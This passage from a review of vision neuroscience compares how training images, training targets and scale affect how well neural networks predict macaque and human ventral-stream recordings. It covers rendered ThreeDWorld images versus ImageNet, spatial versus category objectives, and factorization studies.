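If the score measured something that better vision brings, larger networks and more training images should keep raising it. Gokce and Schrimpf tested this on more than 600 networks, which they trained on photographs under controlled conditions. They fitted a curve to the scores as a function of *C*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³:

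neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*<sup>−0.16</sup>

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>

Increasing *C* from 10,000 to 1 million raises the neural curve from 0.35 to 0.42, and another hundredfold increase raises it only to 0.45. The same two increases raise the behavioural curve from 0.19 to 0.39 and then to 0.54. If the curves were extrapolated without limit, behavioural alignment would become perfect, while neural alignment would level off at 0.48. Networks trained without labels showed the same difference between neural and behavioural alignment.

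The training images mattered more than the size of the network. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best way to use more computation *C* is to increase the number of images in proportion to *C*<sup>0.7</sup> and the number of weights in proportion to *C*<sup>0.3</sup>. The variety of images also mattered. Networks trained only on photographs of places scored lower than the curve for general photographs predicts, and training on handwritten digits hardly raised the score. More training raised scores for IT the most and for V1 the least. Convolutional networks such as ResNets scored fairly high even before training, so part of a ResNet's score comes from its architecture rather than its training images.

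Gokce and colleagues extended the analysis to eight sets of recordings, including scans and other measurements of human brains. Alignment levelled off with more pretraining in all of them. Scores rose most with more brain data for fitting the map. With a linear map and all the available data, the average score was 0.801 on a set of monkey recordings with 22,248 images, compared with 0.245 on one set of human EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. A map that shares most of its weights between subjects raised the monkey score to 0.846 but lowered the scores on two other sets. The same network could score higher with more recordings or a different map, so a score of 0.48 doesn't mean that it captures 48 percent of what the brain does.

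Training the networks directly on brain recordings raised alignment slightly. For a small vision transformer, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. Gokce and colleagues conclude that ordinary pretraining limits alignment, and that a different training signal can raise it further. They acknowledge that predicting brain recordings better doesn't establish that a network works by the same mechanism as the brain.

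### Unfamiliar images

In most benchmarks, the images used to test the map come from the same set as those used to fit it, so the map can benefit from regularities that would not hold in other images. Researchers using human brain scans have fitted maps on responses to photographs of natural scenes and then predicted responses to artificial images. The predictions were less accurate, and models that had looked alike on natural scenes now differed.

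Majaj and colleagues' images would allow a similar test within the V4 and IT benchmarks. A researcher could fit the map on the 640 images that show objects in their standard views, then predict responses to the images in which objects are turned, moved and resized. A network that had learned how objects change with pose should predict these responses better than one that had learned only the standard views. This would test the kind of variation that rendered training images supply, and it would need no new recordings. A test on photographs would need a different set, such as the 22,248 images in the larger collection of monkey recordings, which covers V1, V4 and IT.

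## Rendered and natural images compared on brain alignment

When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs, pretraining on ImageNet gave only a small advantage over pretraining on ThreeDWorld (TDW) images. Xie and colleagues compared the two kinds of image by brain alignment instead. They trained ResNet-50 networks on TDW-117 or on ImageNet and scored them on the public Brain-Score benchmarks. The TDW networks trained on the same 1.3 million images and differed only in their target variables. Each score in the table is the average of five networks with different random starts.

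| Training target | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Mean of the four areas | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.212 | 0.108 | 0.387 | 0.246 | 0.238 | 0.020 |
| Distance | 0.279 | 0.267 | 0.577 | 0.472 | 0.399 | 0.107 |
| Sideways and vertical position | 0.283 | 0.275 | 0.580 | 0.480 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 0.302 | 0.283 | 0.568 | 0.460 | 0.403 | 0.171 |
| Distance, position and rotation | 0.277 | 0.274 | 0.578 | 0.491 | 0.405 | 0.143 |
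| 117 rendered categories | 0.285 | 0.280 | 0.582 | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| All of the above plus object identity | 0.262 | 0.289 | 0.586 | 0.506 | 0.411 | 0.413 |
| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 0.250 | 0.324 | 0.590 | 0.557 | 0.430 | 0.416 |

The networks trained on rendered categories reach 0.412/0.430, or 96 percent, of the ImageNet networks' mean score. This overstates how much the rendered images achieved, because a ResNet-50 with random weights already scores 0.238. A fairer measure is the share of the improvement from training:

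share of gain = (score − untrained score) / (ImageNet score − untrained score)

Training on rendered categories gives a brain alignment score of 0.174, which is 91 percent of the 0.192 from training on natural images. Training on distance alone reaches 84 percent. The shares are lower in IT, the area most closely linked to recognising objects, at 82 percent for rendered categories and 73 percent for distance.

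The means are close partly because the TDW networks predicted V1 better than the ImageNet networks. The networks trained on rendered categories scored 0.035 higher in V1, which offsets about a third of their combined deficit of 0.108 in the other three areas. But the V1 benchmark uses few images. Without V1, the share of gain falls to 85 percent for rendered categories and 79 percent for distance.

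The IT benchmark uses rendered test images, which should, if anything, favour the TDW networks. The ImageNet networks still predicted IT best, so their lead might be larger on photographs. Xie and colleagues suggest that better rendering, or more varied scenes and objects, might close the gap. Their results with the smaller ResNet-18 fit the suggestion about variety. It scored 0.492 in IT when trained on rendered categories and 0.512 when trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 scored 0.045 higher than ResNet-18 with ImageNet training but only 0.009 higher with rendered categories, perhaps because a larger network has little more to learn from 548 3D models.

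On the behavioural benchmark, the networks trained on rendered categories did slightly better than the ImageNet networks, while those trained on distance achieved only 22 percent of the gain. Xie and colleagues point out that the benchmark measures how primates name objects and so may favour networks trained to name them. It also uses only the layer just before the output, so the distance-trained networks' low scores don't conflict with the category information that probes found in the middle layers.

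### More images or more kinds of object

Xie and colleagues also rendered 100 million images and trained ResNet-50 networks on sets of different sizes. Alignment rose with the logarithm of the number of images, then levelled off. This happened at around 1 million images according to their graph's caption, but at 1 to 10 million according to their main text. With 1 million images or more, networks trained on different targets had very similar alignment scores.

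Every network in this experiment trained for 1.5 million batches of 64 images, or 96 million images. With a set of 1 million, each image appeared about 96 times, and with the full 100 million, hardly any appeared more than once. New images beyond the first million therefore added almost nothing over repeating the old ones. This may be because they were new arrangements of the same 548 objects in the same 10 scenes. But Gokce and Schrimpf's curve for networks trained on photographs also levels off, so the plateau may have little to do with rendering.

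The number of categories had a clearer effect. Xie and colleagues made sets of 1.3 million images with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 categories, and networks trained to name the categories matched the recordings better when there were more of them. The researchers had expected alignment to rise with the number of outputs a network learns, so they were surprised that a network trained to output only distance scored almost as high as one with 117 outputs.

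The number of outputs is a poor guide to how much information a label carries, however. A label for one of 117 equally common categories carries 6.9 bits. If all distances are equally likely, a distance label accurate to 1/117 of the range carries the same amount. The distance network also trained on images of more 3D models, using all 548, while a network trained on two categories had only about ten.

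Xie and colleagues also varied the images while keeping the training target fixed. ResNet-18 networks trained to predict distance, position or rotation had higher neural alignment when their images contained 117 object categories rather than one, even though they received no category labels. As with the category probes, this improvement could come simply from the larger number of 3D models. Varying the objects' position in the frame had a smaller effect, and only on networks trained to predict rotation or category.

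### What the ventral stream is optimized for

In *Hierarchical Modular Optimization of Convolutional Networks Achieves Representations Similar to Macaque IT*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2013) built a network based on what they called a long-standing hypothesis that the ventral stream is a series of stages optimized for recognizing objects. Later studies found that networks better at naming objects also predicted ventral stream recordings better. Researchers often took this as a sign that evolution or early development had shaped the stream for recognition.

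Xie and colleagues dispute that inference. Their networks trained on a few spatial variables matched the recordings about as well as networks trained on categories, and alignment rose with spatial accuracy. They argue that the networks match the recordings equally well because they learned similar features. They conclude that ventral stream activity is better understood as a general-purpose description of the scene that supports both naming and locating objects, and that researchers should not assume the stream is optimized only for categorization.

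The scores are about equal only when averaged over the four areas. In IT, networks trained on a single spatial variable scored 0.460 to 0.480, compared with 0.501 for category networks. The gap is wider on some of Brain-Score's private benchmarks. On five private IT benchmarks, spatially trained ResNet-18 networks did significantly worse than category networks on two and significantly better on one.

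All three benchmarks use natural images, which neither group of networks had trained on, so unfamiliar images alone can't explain the difference between the groups. The spatial networks did worse on the two benchmarks that use a fitted linear map and better on the one that compares the dissimilarities between pairs of images. The ranking may therefore depend on the measure as well as the images. In V1, V2 and V4, the two groups did about equally well on most private benchmarks.

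Accuracy and neural alignment are strongly correlated, but this is weak evidence that one causes the other. For ResNet-50 networks, the correlation was 0.975 for distance, 0.941 for position, 0.736 for rotation and 0.958 for category. Xie and colleagues calculated these correlations from networks at different stages of training. Accuracy and alignment both improve during training, so they would correlate even if general improvements in the filters caused both.

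The same problem affects any correlation between naming accuracy and alignment that comes from networks at different stages of training. Xie and colleagues' result therefore weakens the old argument for recognition, because distance accuracy correlates with alignment just as strongly. They go further and write that the correlations support the view that the ventral stream also estimates spatial variables, but a correlation that appears for every target can't single out any of them. Behaviour does distinguish the targets. As networks improved at naming objects, their mistakes became more like those of primates (a correlation of 0.982), but this did not happen for distance (−0.273) or position (−0.073).

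Their third claim, that the networks learned similar features, has better support, because the layers Brain-Score selected to predict each area mostly come before the point where spatial and category networks diverge. But these are also the layers that the training target changes least, so we would expect them to score similarly. Their scores don't show whether the features specific to one target also exist in the brain.

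Xie and colleagues found that networks trained on several targets at once were hardly better aligned with the brain than those trained on one. If distance and rotation networks had learned features that explained different parts of the recordings, a network trained on both should have explained more. The mean score for distance, position and rotation together is 0.405, no higher than for position alone. In IT, however, combining the three raised the score to 0.491, from 0.480 for the best single variable, so the networks may explain slightly different parts of the IT recordings. Researchers could test for such differences more directly by fitting the recordings with the activations of a distance network and a category network together. If the joint fit predicted responses to new images no better than either network alone, the two networks would explain the same part of the neural responses.

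If networks trained on many different targets predict the ventral stream equally well, then we can't use their scores to infer which target shaped the stream, or that its function is spatial. This supports Xie and colleagues' cautious conclusion. They asked whether the stream might be optimized for estimating spatial variables. That question remains open, though the IT and behaviour scores are slight evidence against an exclusively spatial function.

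### Position and pose in IT

Recordings from IT provide more direct evidence that the ventral stream does more than identify objects. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) describes an experiment, published in 2016, that used the rendered test images of the Brain-Score IT benchmark. Linear decoders read an object's position, size and rotation from the IT responses of monkeys that had never learned to name the objects, and the decoders' accuracy correlated with that of people judging the same properties. IT also encoded these properties more explicitly than earlier areas did.

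Training on recognition alone can also increase spatial information, so this doesn't settle what the ventral stream is optimized for. In the 2016 experiment, spatial information rose in the same way from early to late stages in a network trained to name objects. Sörensen and colleagues found something similar in monkeys. They trained three monkeys to match rendered images of eight objects, shown in random positions, sizes and poses, to the correct object, and rewarded only correct choices. They then recorded from IT while these monkeys and three untrained ones simply looked at such images.

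As expected, objects were easier to decode from the trained monkeys' IT. The object's position was also about 21 percent easier to decode, its distance from the centre of the image 34 percent easier and its size 50 percent easier. For rotation, the differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance, though the data could not rule out a moderate effect. When Sörensen and colleagues trained networks on the same task, the networks that best reproduced the changes in how IT encoded the objects also best predicted the gains in decoding position and size.

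This resembles Xie and colleagues' finding that variation in position helps a network encode position even when it is trained on something else. However, the two groups were made up of different monkeys, three in each, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed before training. If the difference did come from training, finding information about an object's position in IT is no evidence against the view that the ventral stream is optimized for recognition.

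IT also carries information with no obvious use for naming objects. In *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026), researchers scanned the brains of macaques while the animals watched striped patterns. The researchers could identify the direction of the stripes from activity all along the ventral stream, including IT. Stripe direction is a much simpler property than object pose, so the result doesn't show how IT handles pose.

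### Factorization as a predictor of neural fit

Lindsey and Issa studied how IT arranges this extra information. They analysed the V4 and IT recordings behind the Brain-Score benchmark and found that the directions that encode identity overlap less with those that encode position and background in IT than in V4. To check whether this separation helps a decoder name objects, they altered the recordings mathematically:

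new response = *W* × (average response to the object) + (response − average response to the object)

*W* is a rotation that aligns the differences between objects with the directions in which responses to a single object vary most. It doesn't change the amount of either kind of variation, so invariance stays the same while factorization falls.

For example, in the factorized code, the cup's activations are (5, 5) from the front and (5, −5) from the side, averaging (5, 0), and the teapot's average is (−5, 0). Turning either object changes only the second activation, so *W* moves the averages to (0, 5) and (0, −5). The cup's activations become (0, 10) and (0, 0), and the teapot's become (0, 0) and (0, −10). Invariance is still 0.5, but the side view of the cup now has the same activations as the front view of the teapot. In the real recordings, the same operation greatly reduced how accurately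 a linear classifier could tell 64 objects apart in both V4 and IT. Invariance alone therefore can't account for how well IT supports naming.

Lindsey and Issa then measured factorization in many networks, trained with or without labels, and compared it with how well each network predicted 12 sets of neural and behavioural data, six from macaques and six from humans. Networks that factorized pose, camera viewpoint, lighting or background more strongly tended to make better predictions. Invariance to background and lighting also went with better predictions, but invariance to pose and viewpoint did not. Training generally increased the networks' factorization of all four variables but made them less invariant to pose and viewpoint.

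Lindsey and Issa still found the link with factorization when they used only ResNet-50 networks, when they compared dissimilarities instead of using fitted maps, and when they measured factorization of pose and viewpoint from natural films instead of artificial images. Factorization and naming accuracy together were more reliable than naming accuracy alone at predicting which networks best matched the brain. In some IT data, alignment levelled off or fell among the most accurate networks, but adding factorization of pose as a predictor removed that pattern.

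The evidence is correlational, as Lindsey and Issa acknowledge, since they didn't train a network to be more factorized and then check whether its alignment improved. Still, it suggests why networks trained on rendered images might match the brain well. TDW-117 varies pose, position and background independently, and a network trained to report one of them may learn to represent it separately from the others. Researchers could test this idea by measuring factorization in Xie and colleagues' networks trained with full and reduced variation, then checking whether the more factorized ones had higher alignment.

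### Networks trained on rendered faces and bodies

Parts of IT respond mainly to faces or bodies, and researchers have used rendering to train networks specifically for those parts. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) treated face perception as computer graphics in reverse. A renderer turns a description of a 3D face into an image, and a network trained on rendered faces can learn to recover the description from the image in a single pass.

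Yilmaz, Shah and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to bodies in *Multiarea processing in body patches of the primate inferotemporal cortex*. They trained a Body Inference Network on images of human and monkey bodies labelled with 3D data to predict a body's shape, posture and viewpoint. They tested it with recordings from two connected body-selective areas of macaque IT. According to Yale Scientific, the monkeys had looked at computer-generated 3D monkeys in different postures and from different viewpoints.

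The network's successive stages matched the progression between the two areas better than widely used vision models did, whether those models were trained with or without labels. The stages also followed the order of computer graphics in reverse, which none of the standard models did. Neuroscience News' *Inverse Graphics* describes this order as a path from the flat image, through an intermediate description that still depends partly on the viewpoint, to a 3D body. Yilmaz and colleagues propose that inferring 3D objects may be a goal of IT in its own right.

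This supports a 3D objective more strongly than Xie and colleagues' scores do, because it concerns the order of processing as well as the quality of the prediction. But the Body Inference Network differed from the standard models in its training images as well as its target. The researchers trained and tested it on bodies, while the standard models trained on broad collections of images. Training a second network on the same body images to identify the individual or the posture category, as Xie and colleagues did with objects, could separate the effect of the images from that of the target.

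*Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* (2020) compared standard convolutional networks with the face areas of macaque IT. The networks explained how neurons respond in the anterior face areas but not in the middle ones, which come earlier in the pathway. Two networks with equal alignment scores for IT as a whole could therefore match different parts of it.

*Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained on rendered faces with people's judgements instead of brain recordings. The study used the Basel face model, a generator based on 3D scans of 200 adults, which represents each face as a list of numbers for shape and texture. On a large touchscreen, 26 people arranged 232 pairs of rendered faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. The study compared these arrangements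 with 16 models, including networks trained on Basel faces to identify the person or to estimate the numbers the generator used for each face.

The distance between two faces, measured in the numbers the generator used to define them, predicted people's judgements of how different the faces were about as well as the activations of the best networks did. The match was close but not linear, because people hardly distinguished degrees of difference between very similar faces or between very different ones. The test faces came from the same generator, so its numbers covered everything that could differ between two faces, whereas photographs also differ in expression, hair and lighting. The result suggests that a description in terms of scene variables captures much of what people see, but it doesn't show that face areas in the brain use one.

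### Which photographs count as natural

ImageNet is only one sample of natural images, and it has no category for people, although several regions of the human visual system respond most strongly to faces and bodies. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced an alternative called ecoset, which contains more than 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen from concrete nouns that people use often in speech.

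They trained ten copies each of AlexNet and their own network, vNet, on ecoset and on ImageNet. They then compared the networks with scans of human higher visual cortex by representational similarity, without fitting anything to the brain data. The late layers of the ecoset networks matched the scans better. On responses to 1,200 natural scenes, these layers accounted for up to 13 percentage points more of the explainable variance with AlexNet and 17 with vNet. On responses to 92 isolated objects, the gains were up to 12 and 9 points. A benefit remained for vNet when both image sets had the same number of images and categories. In early visual areas, neither set was consistently better.

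Mehrer and colleagues call the gains modest, and the largest ones come from particular layers. Still, the choice of photographs matters, so the small difference between TDW-117 and ImageNet isn't a general difference between rendered and natural images. If enough 3D models exist, rendering objects from ecoset's categories in TDW could show whether the deficit in IT comes from the choice of objects or from the rendering. The two results also come from different measures and species, so the 17 points can't be compared with the 0.056 gap in IT.

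*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) scored a broad range of vision models on their alignment with scans of human visual cortex. Most had similar scores, but models from the Taskonomy family consistently did worse than all the others. Taskonomy is a collection of networks, each trained on a different task, such as estimating depth or outlining the regions of a scene. Their low scores are evidence against the idea that almost any visual task gives good alignment. However, Taskonomy's training images all show building interiors, so the narrow range of images, rather than the tasks, may explain the result. That would agree with Xie and colleagues' finding that training on a single category lowers alignment.

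### Tests that separate the networks better

With a fitted linear map, the best models in *Only Brains Align with Brains* predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did. In nearly every brain region, such a benchmark can no longer distinguish between good models. This limit may partly explain why spatially trained and category-trained networks score similarly, though Xie and colleagues used recordings from monkeys rather than scans of people.

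The brain pathway that a network resembles most can depend on the measure. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared an AlexNet trained on object recognition with the human ventral, lateral and dorsal streams, the last of which is traditionally linked to locating objects. With a linear map, the network predicted the dorsal stream best, at 0.232, compared with 0.180 for the ventral stream and 0.179 for the lateral. With a stricter measure based on sparse components of the responses, it scored 0.187 for the ventral stream but only 0.058 for the dorsal and 0.047 for the lateral, close to an untrained network.

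On this evidence, networks trained on recognition resemble the ventral stream in a way they don't resemble the other streams, and a linear map fails to detect this. That favours the traditional view. The obvious next step is to apply the same measure to networks trained on distance or rotation. If they also matched the ventral stream and not the dorsal one, Xie and colleagues' argument would be much stronger. A match to the dorsal stream instead would support the old division between "what" and "where", with evidence from networks trained on identical images.

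Training on spatial information can also supplement other methods. Xie and colleagues note that contrastive training on cropped and resized images may destroy information about where an object is. *Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral Visual Stream via Relative Position Predictivity* (2025) presents a way to improve models of the ventral stream that learn without labels, by having them predict relative position. This fits the view that the stream serves several purposes, and it allows training for both recognition and location.

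*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) offers a way to test whether two networks with equal scores predict the same parts of the brain's response. The study used scans of eight people who had viewed the same natural images, and looked for response patterns that recur reliably when a person sees the same image again. It then measured how well each pattern could be predicted from another person's brain and from a vision model. In the visual areas studied, a small number of patterns were reproducible, and models with good overall accuracy could still miss patterns that other people's brains predicted. Applying this analysis to Xie and colleagues' networks would show whether those trained on distance and those trained on categories predict the same patterns, and whether ImageNet networks lead in IT because they predict patterns that both of the other kinds miss.
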